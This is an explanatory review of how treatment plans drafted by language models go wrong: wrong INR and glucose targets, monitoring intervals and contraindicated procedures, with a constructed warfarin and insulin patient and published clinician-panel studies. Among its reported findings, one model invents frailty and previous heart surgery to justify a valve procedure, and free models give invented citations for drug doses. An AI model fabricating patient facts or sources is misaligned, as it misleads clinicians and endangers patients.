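# Wrong target ranges, monitoring intervals and contraindicated procedures in treatment plans drafted by language models

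## What a treatment plan specifies and how it can be clinically wrong

A treatment plan lists a patient's drugs and doses, the test results to aim for, the tests and procedures needed, and the date of the next check. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft these plans for clinicians, and patients ask chatbots for them directly. Many of the drafts read well, but some contain a wrong number, a procedure the patient must not have, or standard advice that is wrong for that patient. One such error can do serious harm even if the rest of the plan is correct.

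### The parts of a plan and how a model drafts one

Much of a treatment plan consists of numbers, including diagnostic cutoffs, treatment thresholds, target ranges and monitoring intervals. *Diabetes Care in the Hospital* (2024), a chapter in the 2025 edition of the American Diabetes Association's (ADA) annual standards, defines high blood sugar in hospital patients as a glucose above 140 mg/dL. Treatment starts or intensifies when two readings within 24 hours confirm a glucose of 180 mg/dL or above. The goal is then 100 to 180 mg/dL on an ordinary ward and 140 to 180 mg/dL for most patients in intensive care. Nurses measure glucose before meals if the patient is eating, every four to six hours if not, and every 30 minutes to two hours during treatment with intravenous insulin.

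Even this small part of a plan contains a cut-off for diagnosis, a cut-off for acting, a target and a monitoring interval, which is the time until the test should be repeated. A draft that gives the cut-off for starting insulin as 140 mg/dL instead of 180 mg/dL would lead clinicians to give insulin to patients who do not need it. This is a threshold error, in which the action is right but the target or cut-off that governs it has the wrong number. The 2026 edition keeps the 180 mg/dL cut-off, according to the summary in NEJM Clinician.

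An LLM drafts a plan from a prompt with the patient's details and a request. It produces the plan one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, according to probabilities it computes from the prompt and the text so far. If it isn't given the guideline text, its guideline values come only from its parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. The training text will usually have included several editions of the same guideline, plus textbooks and articles that quote old values, and no step checks which edition is in force.

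The alternative is retrieval. A search program finds the passages in guidelines or other documents that best match the question and copies them into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. ESC Chat, a tool from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), appears to work this way. ESC (2025) describes the tool's answers as "based exclusively on current ESC Clinical Practice Guidelines".

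Retrieval keeps a model from relying on old guideline editions only if the document collection is current. The European Society of Cardiology requires a licence from anyone who builds its guideline text into software, and developers without one may instead use secondary summaries, which go out of date. Empendium's *Antithrombotic treatment in patients with mechanical prosthetic valves*, a table in an online medical reference, still lists warfarin targets from the 2021 European valve guideline, although a 2025 edition has replaced it.

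Even with the right document in the prompt, the model can take a value from the wrong row of a table, or the patient's record may lack the fact that decides which row applies. *Risks of bleeding vs. thromboembolism in patients with mechanical valves* (Glatzel et al., 2026) reviewed 409 people in Oxfordshire who take warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, because they have a mechanical heart valve. Eight of them had no correctly documented valve type, and others had a target that did not fit their valve. If the valve type is missing, a model drafting from the record has no basis for choosing the target and can at best ask for the valve type.

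### Reference range and target range

A reference range is the span of a test result found in most healthy people, usually the middle 95%. A target range is the span in which treatment aims to keep a particular patient's result. The two can differ widely. For example, doctors adjust the dose of the anticoagulant warfarin using the INR (international normalized ratio), a measure of how slowly blood clots. A healthy person not taking warfarin has an INR of about 1. A patient taking it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart, usually has a target of 2.0 to 3.0. The laboratory may flag this patient's result of 2.5 as abnormal even though it is within the target range. A treatment plan that lowered the INR to the normal range would remove the patient's protection against stroke.

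The glucose target also differs from the healthy range, though by less. A healthy adult's fasting glucose is about 70 to 99 mg/dL, while the ADA's goal for ward patients starts at 100 because insulin can lower glucose too far. The ADA committee notes that a fasting value below 100 in a hospital patient predicts hypoglycemia (low blood sugar) within the next 24 hours.

The target range for a test also depends on the patient and the purpose of treatment. An INR of 2.2 is on target for a patient with atrial fibrillation but too low for one with a mechanical mitral valve.

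### Five kinds of error

Researchers sort the errors in drafted plans in many ways, and Farrow and colleagues use 13 types. Five are enough here:

- Wrong reference or target range: the plan misstates what is normal, or aims at a range that suits other patients.
- Wrong dose or schedule: the drug is right and the amount or timing is not. When a patient moves from an insulin infusion to injections, for instance, the ADA committee wants the long-acting injection two hours before the infusion stops. An injection at the moment it stops leaves a gap in which glucose can climb.
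- Wrong monitoring interval: the next test comes too late to catch a problem, or so early and so often that it burdens the patient for nothing.
- Contraindicated drug or procedure: the plan includes something that a feature of the patient makes unsafe, either always or unless the benefit outweighs the risk.
- Protocol-like advice: the plan follows a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient or the setting.

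These kinds of error overlap. For example, a standard target for an unusual patient is both a wrong range and protocol-like advice, so two graders can reasonably classify it differently.

Some contraindications always apply. Direct oral anticoagulants (DOACs), such as apixaban, are newer drugs commonly used for atrial fibrillation, but the ESC lists them as contraindicated in anyone with a mechanical heart valve. According to Glatzel and colleagues, trials of dabigatran and apixaban in these patients ended early because too many of them had clots. Other contraindications are temporary and end once a drug has worn off.

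Errors of all five kinds can be errors of commission, which recommend something that should not be done, or errors of omission, which leave out something that should be done. Omissions are harder to see because the reader has to know what is missing, and in one benchmark they made up most of the severe errors. Some errors can be classified either way. For example, if a plan orders a procedure without an instruction to stop warfarin first, a grader could count the error as a harmful order or a missing one.

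Researchers often grade how serious the harm is on a five-step scale from the World Health Organization (WHO). "None" means no symptoms and no need for treatment. "Mild" harm is minor or short-lived and needs little more than extra observation. "Moderate" harm requires further treatment or a longer hospital stay, or causes lasting damage. "Severe" harm requires a life-saving or other major intervention, shortens life, or causes major permanent loss of function. The last step is death. WHO designed the scale for incidents that have already happened, but someone grading a draft plan has to imagine what would happen if it were carried out. Most patients escape the worst consequence of a bad order, so the grade depends heavily on whether the grader considers the likely outcome or the worst one.

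### A constructed example

The following patient and plan are invented. A frail 84-year-old woman is on a general ward with a urinary infection. She has a mechanical mitral valve of a modern two-leaflet design and also has atrial fibrillation. She takes warfarin, and insulin for type 2 diabetes. Her glucose has dropped below 54 mg/dL twice this week, a level that needs immediate correction. Her memory and her walking have become worse, and the team has booked a non-urgent lumbar puncture, in which a doctor passes a needle into the lower spine to sample the fluid there. Yesterday she started the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. An LLM drafts this plan:

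1. Continue warfarin, target INR 2.0 to 3.0.
2. Adjust insulin to keep glucose at 80 to 110 mg/dL.
3. Recheck INR in four weeks.
4. Lumbar puncture on Tuesday; continue regular medicines.
5. Long-term goal: HbA1c below 7%.

Nothing here looks absurd, and most of the lines would be fine for somebody else.

#### The INR target

The INR range of 2.0 to 3.0 suits her atrial fibrillation but is too low for her valve. For any mechanical valve in the mitral position, the 2025 guideline from the ESC and the European Association for Cardio-Thoracic Surgery (EACTS) sets a target of 3.0, with a range of 2.5 to 3.5. The target rises to 3.5 if the patient has a further clotting risk, such as a major clot within the past year. Because the wrong and right ranges overlap between 2.5 and 3.0, the error may go unnoticed for weeks. If her INR then came back at 2.1, the ward would see a value within the plan's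 range and leave the dose alone, even though 2.1 is too low for her valve.

The danger is a clot that jams the valve. *Successful Medical Management of Obstructive Mechanical Mitral Valve Thrombosis* puts the yearly incidence of valve thrombosis at 0.1% to 5.7%, with a higher risk for mitral valves and for patients whose INR is too low. It lists fluid in the lungs and circulatory shock among the results. The added risk from poor INR control is less certain. *Oxidative Stress Related to Mechanical Heart Valves* cites 0.55 clotting events per 100 patient-years under good control and 1.31 under poor control, but the confidence interval for the second figure runs from 0.48 to 3.57. The worst outcome on the WHO scale is death, though a few weeks at an INR of 2.1 would most likely cause no harm.

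Setting a high INR target to be safe would also be a mistake. Over 12 months, Glatzel and colleagues counted 32 hospital visits for possible bleeding, by 22 patients, and one clot, which caused a stroke in an 82-year-old man whose INR was 2.2. These patients were already taking warfarin, which had prevented most clots, so the low clot count does not show that clots matter less than bleeding. The team did not establish how many of the seven suspected bleeds inside the skull were real.

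A grader using an old edition of a guideline could mark a correct target wrong. The 2021 European table, as Empendium reproduces it, counted the mitral position as a risk factor and set the target INR for mechanical mitral valves by model: 3.0 for several named models, 3.5 for other two-leaflet valves and 4.0 for the older designs most prone to clots. The 2025 edition sets 3.0 for all of them unless the patient has a further risk factor.

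US and European guidelines also differ on INR targets for aortic valves. The 2020 US guideline allows an INR of 1.5 to 2.0 plus aspirin for one brand, the On-X, in patients without other risk factors. The 2021 European guideline cautioned that home testing may have contributed to the good results in the trial behind this range. The 2025 European guideline permits 1.5 to 2.5 for modern aortic valves in patients at high risk of bleeding. These lower ranges do not apply to the woman in the example, whose valve is mitral.

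#### The glucose target

A blood glucose target of 80 to 110 mg/dL was once considered reasonable. Van den Berghe and colleagues found that it cut deaths in a surgical intensive care unit by 40% compared with a target of 180 to 215. Larger trials in several hospitals, including NICE-SUGAR, then compared it with a target of 140 to 180. *Diabetes Care in the Hospital* reports that tight control brought no significant benefit, 10 to 15 times as much hypoglycemia, and slightly more deaths (27.5% against 25%). The older result still appears widely in the medical literature, so a model relying only on its training data could easily reproduce it.

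This patient needs a looser glucose target than the standard ward goal of 100 to 180 mg/dL. The ADA committee accepts values up to 250 in people at high risk of hypoglycemia, and two readings below 54 in a week put her in that group. Under the drafted target, a nurse who sees a glucose of 130 would raise the insulin. The extra insulin could make the patient confused or cause a fall, a seizure or loss of consciousness, so the plausible harm ranges from mild to severe, and death is possible.

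Guideline panels have mostly extrapolated glucose targets for ward patients from intensive care, and their targets differ. The Austrian guideline, *Hospital diabetes management (Update 2026)*, recommends 140 to 180 mg/dL for most ward patients on insulin, but notes that the evidence is limited. The Joint British Diabetes Societies recommend 6.0 to 10.0 mmol/L (about 108 to 180 mg/dL) and accept 4.0 to 12.0 mmol/L, with changes to the lower limit for patients on insulin; *Retrospective observational study of the association of peak blood glucose* presents this alongside the ADA range. A draft plan with a target of 100 to 180 mg/dL is therefore correct in Boston, but its lower limit is too low in Vienna. A target of 80 to 110 mg/dL is wrong in both cities.

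#### The next INR test

Four weeks is a reasonable interval for a patient whose INR has been steady, but hers is about to change. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole blocks the liver enzyme that clears the more potent form of warfarin, so warfarin builds up and the INR rises within days. Anticoagulation clinics commonly retest within three to seven days of starting such an antibiotic and again after it ends, and a hospital ward can test daily. Leaving the INR out of the plan would also have been an error, but perhaps a safer one, since staff might have followed their usual routine, whereas a date four weeks away implies that no earlier test is necessary.

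The harm is bleeding, which could range from a nosebleed, counted as mild or moderate, to a severe or fatal bleed into the brain. Five of the people who came to hospital in Oxfordshire with possible bleeds had an INR above 5, although the most common range was 3 to 4, only slightly above this woman's correct target.

#### The lumbar puncture

A lumbar puncture in a fully anticoagulated patient can cause bleeding that compresses the nerves and may lead to permanent paralysis. The contraindication here is one of timing, and the test could have waited. Under the 2025 European guideline, doctors stop warfarin at least four days before major elective procedures, aim for an INR below 1.5 on the day, and restart within 24 hours or as soon as is safe. Patients stay on warfarin for minor procedures, such as dental extractions, cataract surgery and pacemaker implantation. A model may write "continue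 regular medicines" because a lumbar puncture looks minor, but the needle enters a closed space where even a small bleed is dangerous and nobody can press on it.

Stopping warfarin without replacing it would be a different error, an omission, because it leaves the valve unprotected for days. Clinicians usually prevent this by bridging, which means injecting heparin, a short-acting anticoagulant, while the INR is low. The heparin must also be stopped before the needle, at least 24 hours before for the common low-molecular-weight form at full dose.

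Guidelines have disagreed about who needs bridging. According to Glatzel and colleagues, the 2021 European guideline advised bridging for every mechanical valve at major surgery, while the US guideline advised it only for mitral valves, older aortic valves, and aortic valves in patients with other clotting risks. The 2025 European edition has moved towards the American position, and the Oxfordshire service has stopped bridging patients with two-leaflet aortic valves. All of them favor bridging for a mitral valve. A plan without heparin would therefore be an error for a patient with a mechanical mitral valve, but defensible if the same valve were in the aortic position and the patient had no other clotting risks.

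#### The HbA1c goal

HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months, and the usual goal for adults is below 7%. This target is the clearest piece of protocol-like advice in the draft, and it may be right for fit older people. *Type 1 diabetes, ageing and frailty* reports goals of below 7.0% to 7.5% for robust older adults with type 1 diabetes and below 8% for frail ones. In severe frailty with a short life expectancy, the aim is to avoid hypoglycemia, whatever the HbA1c. For elective surgery, the ADA's 2026 standards recommend only that HbA1c be below 8% in the three months beforehand (Guideline Central, 2026).

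Recommended HbA1c targets for frail older adults vary by organization. *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults* lists below 8% from the American Geriatrics Society, 8% to 9% from the US veterans' and defense departments, and 7.1% to 8.5% from the Canadian diabetes association. *Association between HbA1c status relative to individualized targets* describes Japanese guidance that adds a lower limit. A result below that limit may be a sign of overtreatment, particularly in someone on insulin. A target of 8.3% would fall within the Canadian and US departments' ranges but exceed the American Geriatrics Society's limit. The drafted goal is stricter than any of these bodies would set for her, and a doctor who pursued it would add insulin and cause more of the hypoglycemia she already has.

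The plan has to reduce the insulin that is causing her dangerous drops in glucose, as well as raise her HbA1c target from 7% to 8%. HbA1c reflects average glucose, so a patient with a high HbA1c can still have these drops.

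## Clinician panels that graded drug choices, doses and target ranges

The most direct way to find errors in drafted plans is to show the plans to clinicians and ask what they would change. The patients are invented or their care is over, so the errors can't hurt anyone. A panel could catch any kind of error, but in practice it catches the kinds its scoring sheet covers. Most sheets have covered drugs and doses, but seldom target ranges or the date of the next test.

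### Drug regimens in intensive care

*Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude-2 and Llama-2-70b in autumn 2023. All four are now several generations old. Critical care clinicians wrote eight cases involving conditions such as sepsis, pneumonia and shock, and chose a correct medication list for each by majority vote. The prompt included one case and its list as an example, and each model wrote lists for the other seven cases. Seven critical care pharmacists, who did not know which model had written which list, marked every drug "continue" or "discontinue" and gave a reason.

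The pharmacists kept between 54.6% (Claude-2) and 67.3% (GPT-4) of the drugs. Over all seven cases, the median pharmacist found between 29 (GPT-4) and 48 (Llama-2) medication errors, or about 4.1 to 6.9 per regimen.

Most of these "errors" were not dangerous orders. Across GPT-4's seven regimens, pharmacists counted a median of 19 drugs that needed optimization, 7 that had no indication and 1 overt error. Replacing a twice-daily blood pressure drug with a once-daily one, for example, counts as optimization. Claude-2 had the most overt errors, a median of 4 across its seven regimens.

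The abstract also reports life-threatening recommendations in 16.3% to 57.1% of the regimens, but these percentages are shares of 49 reviews rather than regimens. Each model wrote only seven regimens, and seven pharmacists reviewed each one.

| Model (autumn 2023) | Reviews reporting a life-threatening recommendation, of 49 | Regimens that at least one pharmacist flagged, of 7 | Average number of pharmacists flagging each of those regimens, of 7 |
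|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 (16.3%) | 3 | 2.7 |
| Llama-2-70b | 14 (28.6%) | 6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19 (38.8%) | 7 | 2.7 |
| Claude-2 | 28 (57.1%) | 7 | 4.0 |

The results look much worse when counted by regimen. Three of GPT-4's seven regimens and all of Claude-2's seemed life-threatening to at least one pharmacist. But the pharmacists often disagreed. When one of them saw a threat to life in a GPT-4 regimen, most of the others usually did not. The study let each pharmacist define "life-threatening", so some of the disagreement may come from different definitions.

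In the worst published example, a model recommended a 250 mL bolus of 23.4% saline for a patient with raised pressure inside the skull. Clinicians usually give 30 mL of this very concentrated salt solution. The larger volume contains about 58 grams of salt rather than 7, and Chase and colleagues expected it to cause serious harm or death. A 250 mL bolus is common for 3% saline, so the model may have combined the weaker solution's volume with the stronger one's concentration. The choice of drug was reasonable, so a reviewer who checked only whether the right drugs were listed would have missed the error.

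The panel also found problems with targets. In one case GPT-3.5 ordered the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours with a target trough (the blood level just before the next dose) of 15 to 20 mg/L. In another it ordered a single dose and gave no target. In 2020, US guidance stopped recommending that trough target for serious infections with resistant staphylococcus, partly because of kidney damage, so the order with a target may have been more outdated than the one without. Models also copied the fixed rate for norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, from the patient's current medication list. A usable order gives a blood pressure goal and lets the nurse adjust the rate to reach it.

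Other errors came from applying a rule without accounting for the details of the case. GPT-3.5 identified sepsis and recommended the standard 30 mL/kg of fluid for a patient who had already received it. One list still included baclofen, a muscle relaxant, for a patient with no spasticity.

The models also struggled to adjust doses for poor kidney function, and this problem has lasted. In *User Beware* (October 2026), Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked freely available models for antibiotic doses for patients with acute kidney injury on continuous dialysis. The doses varied widely, often conflicted with the published literature, and sometimes came with invented citations. Free models are not the strongest available, but a hurried clinician is likely to use one.

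### Diabetes plans compared with physicians' plans

Chase and colleagues did not ask clinicians to write regimens for the same patients, so their error counts have no human baseline. *Evaluating the Performance and Safety of Large Language Models* (Mondal, Naskar and colleagues, 2025) included a human baseline for type 2 diabetes. In May 2024, the researchers gave GPT-4 and three physicians the records of 50 patients from a private practice in West Bengal. Two of the researchers used the ADA's guidelines to write a reference plan for each patient, and a third compared the plans from GPT-4 and the physicians with it.

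GPT-4 left out an average of 1.76 drugs per plan, compared with 1.15 for the physicians, but it added fewer unnecessary drugs (0.40 compared with 0.68). Among the correctly chosen drugs, GPT-4 got 0.86 doses wrong per plan, compared with 0.74 for the physicians, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A combined error score, scaled by the number of drugs the patient already took, was also about the same for both.

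The physicians' results are a reason for caution about the reference plans. Working from real records, three qualified doctors each averaged about one missed drug and somewhat less than one wrong dose per plan. They may have been careless, but it is at least as likely that many of these patients had more than one reasonable treatment and the reference plan included only one.

The safety findings are harder to explain away. Eight of GPT-4's 50 plans (16%) had a safety problem, and in five of them it was a raised risk of hypoglycemia. In the other three, GPT-4:

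- kept an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that puts sugar into the urine, in a patient with recurrent urinary infections;
- continued saxagliptin in a patient with heart failure, which the drug can worsen;
- raised the dose of atorvastatin despite abnormal liver tests.

Each of these drugs is standard for people with diabetes, but each patient's record contained a reason to avoid the drug or hold the dose. The researchers did not check the physicians' plans for safety problems, so the 16% rate cannot be compared with theirs.

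Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of ChatGPT in personalized glucose-lowering strategy development*, found that ChatGPT-4o's treatment plans scored lower on the hardest cases than on simple ones. They tested the model, which dates from May 2024, on 30 past cases from a hospital in Shenzhen. Three senior endocrinologists scored its plans from 0 to 100, along with plans from general practitioners and junior hospital specialists. Overall, ChatGPT-4o averaged 82, the general practitioners 80 and the junior specialists 86. On simple cases, the model averaged 90 and beat the general practitioners. On the hardest cases, it averaged 76, while the junior specialists still averaged 86.

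Only ChatGPT-4o produced plans that scored below 60, the cut-off for "unacceptable". One was for a 34-year-old man with a body mass index of 57.7, severe sleep apnea and a blood oxygen saturation of 85% (95% or more is normal). The model suggested metformin, rising to 1,000 mg twice a day. Metformin can, in rare cases, cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and low oxygen raises the risk. When the researchers gave the model the US regulator's warning, it kept metformin at the same final dose and added advice to monitor the man's kidneys, although his kidney function was normal and the danger came from his low oxygen.

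The man's HbA1c was 6.3%, already below the usual goal of 7%, so he had little need to lower his glucose further. Another drug on the model's list might have helped him through weight loss.

The other unacceptable plan included a DPP-4 inhibitor for an 81-year-old woman with pancreatic cancer. The graders judged this imprudent, but another panel could reasonably have accepted it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that pancreatic cancer is not a formal contraindication and that large studies have not consistently linked these drugs to pancreatic disease.

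The scoring sheet was more lenient in other ways. It gave 30% of the marks to the safety of the drugs and 10% to avoiding contraindications, so a plan that earned no marks for either could still score 60 and count as acceptable. Another 20% went to managing side effects, which included monitoring for them. But the researchers gave the graders only the drug treatment from ChatGPT-4o's answers, rewritten into a standard template, and left out the separate part on monitoring and follow-up. A recheck date six months too late in that part would not have lowered the model's score.

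None of these diabetes panels reported the glucose or HbA1c range that a plan targeted. The risk of hypoglycemia in the five plans may have come from targets that were too low, excessive doses, or both, but the published counts do not separate these causes. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, a review from October 2026, says there are few rigorous evaluations of models on diabetes medication questions.

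The most recent insulin study, *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* (Healey, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tests much newer models on a narrower question. In its prompts, the caregiver of a child with type 1 diabetes reports a glucose of 250 to 400 mg/dL and asks what to do now. Insulin from an earlier injection keeps working for hours, so a second dose too soon can push glucose dangerously low. In 34% of its answers, Claude Opus 5.5 recommended immediate insulin without an adequate warning about insulin still active in the body. The share was 58% for the Claude chat interface and 98% for ChatGPT's.

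Such answers became very rare when the prompt mentioned a recent injection or meal. The models evidently had the relevant knowledge, but their answers often included neither a question about the missing fact nor a warning that it mattered. Another model, GPT-5.5, graded the answers instead of a clinician panel, and one person checked 200 of its verdicts.

### Warfarin advice and heart drugs

Warfarin would be a good test of target ranges because the correct INR range depends on why the patient takes it. Erkan, Rahman and colleagues (2025) came close to such a test in *ChatGPT and Gemini in warfarin counseling*. In July 2025 they put 40 common patient questions to ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four cardiovascular surgeons rated the answers from 1 to 5. One question asked for the target INR for a patient on warfarin, and another came from a patient worried about an INR above 3. Neither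 question gave the reason for treatment, so a good answer would have to ask for it or cover the main possibilities.

The surgeons gave both models an average of about 4.5 out of 5, and harmful or clearly wrong advice was rare. They took marks off mainly for oversimplifying and for omitting safety warnings, such as the need for individual INR monitoring. Some answers were also ambiguous about dose changes or interactions with food and other drugs. The article does not report the INR ranges the models quoted.

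This kind of advice is hard to score, as two answers about warfarin show. When asked whether patients can adjust their own dose, ChatGPT-4o simply said no. Gemini also advised against it, but described programs in which trained patients test their INR at home and adjust the dose by a set procedure. Guidelines support these programs for selected patients, and patients in trials had fewer complications. ChatGPT-4o's answer was therefore incomplete, but safer for a patient who might skim Gemini's longer answer and miss the conditions.

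In *ChatGPT Performance Deteriorated in Patients with Comorbidities When Providing Cardiological Therapeutic Consultations*, Hao and Chen (2025) examined whether a model gives the same advice each time it is asked about heart disease combined with another illness. They paired five heart conditions with five other diseases, such as atrial fibrillation with kidney failure, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the ten best drugs for each pair. They ran every prompt ten times in January and February 2024. Five cardiologists then classified each suggested drug by majority vote.

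The cardiologists approved about 85% of GPT-3.5's suggestions and 87% of GPT-4's, but GPT-4 recommended contraindicated drugs more often and in more scenarios. Both models suggested contraindicated drugs for atrial fibrillation with kidney failure, one of which was dabigatran, an anticoagulant that the kidneys clear. Another contraindicated suggestion was carvedilol for a patient with asthma who had had a heart attack. Doctors routinely give beta-blockers such as carvedilol after heart attacks, but carvedilol can also tighten the airways.

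Over ten runs, GPT-4 named an average of 14.8 different drugs per scenario, though each answer could list only ten. So one clinician might have seen a contraindicated drug that a colleague asking the same question did not. The two models also differed from each other. On average, only 42% of the drugs that either model named appeared in both models' answers.

The prompt probably made the models look worse than they were by requiring ten options. Few patients with atrial fibrillation and kidney failure have ten good options, so a model that must list ten will run out of safe ones. The title's claim that performance "deteriorated" is also weaker than it sounds, because the study had no patients with heart disease alone and relied on a comparison with an earlier study, which reported 99% approval for simpler cases.

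Newer models do better on some of these tasks. Erkan and colleagues cite tests on atrial fibrillation in which 45% of ChatGPT-4's answers were complete and accurate in 2023, and 73% were in 2024.

### When to stop an anticoagulant before a procedure

Two panels from 2026 used far more capable models, and both asked how long before an operation or injection the patient should stop an anticoagulant or other antithrombotic drug.

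Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız (2026), in *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, gave four models 100 invented surgical cases in February and March 2026. The prompt told the models to follow the 2022 European guideline on anesthesia for patients taking antithrombotic drugs. Two anesthesiologists rated each part of the answer from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 5 and said whether they would follow the recommendation.

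| Model | Ratings that found the decision to stop or continue the drug appropriate | Ratings that found the timing completely inappropriate | Ratings that would follow the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 91% | 42% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 32.5% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 21% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 99% | 4% | 48.5% |

All four models nearly always made the right decision about whether to stop the drug, but three of them often got the interval wrong. Like the saline dose error in intensive care, these timing errors occurred in otherwise sensible plans. Qwen had by far the best timing, but it postponed surgery in 47 of the 100 cases, and the raters often thought the surgery should have gone ahead.

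GPT-5.4 also tended to recommend spinal anesthesia where the raters thought it was wrong. Its explanations often repeated the same general statement, that the patient's clotting tests and platelet count were fine and a spinal injection was safe. The raters gave its reasoning the lowest rating 127 times, 109 of them because of this statement. The statement reads well and fits most surgical patients, but these patients were taking drugs that affect clotting, some of which barely change routine test results.

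Willson, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished intervals that were too short from those that were too long, which a rating of 1 for timing does not do. In March 2026 they gave 25 cases to ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1 and asked when to stop the drug before a spinal or nerve-block injection and when to restart it. Reviewers compared each model's 50 answers with the 2025 US guideline.

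Both models matched the guideline in just over 60% of answers. ChatGPT's times were dangerously short in 20% of answers and never too long, and it gave no time in the remaining 16%. Gemini's times were too short in 12% and too long in 22%. With 50 answers per model, the difference in dangerous errors could easily be chance, but the difference in overcautious ones is unlikely to be.

Both companies have since released stronger models, so these numbers may understate how well their current models perform. The guideline was also new, so some of the wrong times may have come from the previous edition.

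### How far graders agree, and what a small panel can show

If two graders mark most plans "appropriate", they will often agree by luck. Researchers therefore use chance-corrected measures of agreement. The most common for two graders is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each grader uses each score. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two graders, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings and ordered scores. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two scores are close.

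The two anesthesiologists in the surgical study gave DeepSeek's choice of anesthetic the same score in 79.2% of cases. Because they gave most of these choices a 5, chance would have produced about 66% agreement. Their agreement exceeded chance by about 13 of a possible 34 percentage points, giving a kappa of 0.39. Neither scored any of these choices below 3, so they disagreed only about whether an acceptable choice was a good one. The weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.63.

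Kappa also depends on how common errors are. On timing, the same two doctors agreed in 96% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 97% for Qwen, yet the kappas were 0.93 and 0.78. Nearly all of Qwen's ratings were 5, so chance agreement was about 87%, and a few disagreements lowered kappa sharply. As models make fewer errors, kappa can fall even if the graders are as consistent as before.

Hao and Chen's five cardiologists reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. A majority vote on each drug hides their disagreement. If three cardiologists call a drug acceptable and two call it contraindicated, the final table lists it as acceptable.

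Some published figures could be mistaken for chance-corrected agreement. Wang and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80 for their three experts, which measures whether the experts ranked the plans in a similar order. It would be just as high if one expert always scored 20 points below the others, which would turn many "satisfactory" plans into "acceptable" ones. Mondal and colleagues report correlations of 0.51 to 0.67 among their three physicians, but the physicians wrote the plans and a single researcher graded them. The correlations therefore measure how far the physicians tended to go wrong on the same patients, not whether a second grader would have found the same errors. Erkan and colleagues do not report how well their surgeons agreed.

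High agreement between graders does not prove they are right. Two doctors from the same department may share a habit that colleagues elsewhere would reject, and even guideline committees disagree on INR and glucose targets.

A small panel can establish that a model makes a particular error, such as ordering 250 mL of 23.4% saline, from a single plan, but estimating how often such errors happen takes many plans. Eight unsafe plans out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 29%. If a panel reads seven plans and finds no dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 35%. Adding graders makes the verdict on each plan more reliable but does not enlarge the sample of plans. Researchers also tend to pick harder-than-average cases to challenge the model, so even a precise rate would not carry over to an ordinary clinic.

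The rule for combining graders' judgments can change the result as much as the model does. In *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of small models with extra training on patient records, five endocrinologists assessed 300 recommendations. At least one endocrinologist considered 32 of the recommendations (10.7%) potentially risky. If all five read every recommendation, the average share each objected to could be anywhere from about 2% (no two objected to the same one) to 10.7% (all five objected to the same 32).

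## Comparisons of recommended procedures with specialist decisions

Some studies give a model the same facts that specialists had about real patients, then count how often it chooses the same operation or other treatment. This is cheaper than having clinician panels judge each plan on its merits, and it can cover thousands of patients. When the model and the specialists disagree, the model's choice may be a reasonable alternative that another team would have chosen, or it may be unsuitable, offering the patient less benefit or more risk. At worst it is contraindicated, like a clot-dissolving drug for someone who is bleeding into the brain. An agreement rate counts all of these as the same error, so the individual cases matter as much as the totals.

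### Surgical or catheter valve replacement

Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. A surgeon can open the chest and replace the valve, or a doctor can thread a new one into place on a catheter. The 2021 European guideline favored surgery for patients under 75 at low surgical risk and the catheter for older or high-risk patients.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice Guideline–Concordant Treatment*, tested nine models on 80 patients with severe stenosis. In 2022, a Berlin heart team of cardiologists, surgeons, imaging specialists and anesthesiologists had chosen a catheter procedure for 56 of them and surgery for 24. The models received the unedited medical reports or short case summaries written by physicians. The researchers tested both versions with and without a summary of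 the guideline, and asked every question ten times.

On the unedited reports, the models agreed poorly with the heart team. The best kappa was 0.22, from DeepSeek-R1, and the worst was −0.47, which is worse than chance. Adding the guideline digest raised DeepSeek-R1's kappa to 0.40 but barely changed the other models' scores. When the models received both the handwritten summaries and the digest, the best kappa was 0.63. Their main difficulty was therefore finding the deciding facts in long reports, more than knowing the guideline. The summaries also made the task easier by listing exactly the features that the heart team records when it makes its decision.

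Given unedited reports, every model except BioGPT, a small early model, recommended catheter valves more often than the team did. Raw agreement would hide this bias, because a model that always answered "catheter" would match the team in 70% of cases but have a kappa of 0. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that the models' training text contained more about catheter valves than about surgery.

The published cases range from absurd to debatable:

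- PaLM 2 recommended the catheter for a 56-year-old man whose estimated risk of dying from surgery was 0.55%. It cited severe frailty and previous heart surgery, and had invented both. The procedure was unsuitable, since a man of 56 needs a valve that lasts for decades and surgical valves have the longer record.
- BioGPT recommended a heart transplant for a 75-year-old woman. It also chose open surgery for a frail 69-year-old man with cirrhosis who was on long-term ventilation after a cardiac arrest, which comes close to a contraindicated operation.
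- DeepSeek-R1 chose the catheter for a 65-year-old man on dialysis. The team chose surgery because his overall risk scores were low, but another team might have hesitated too.
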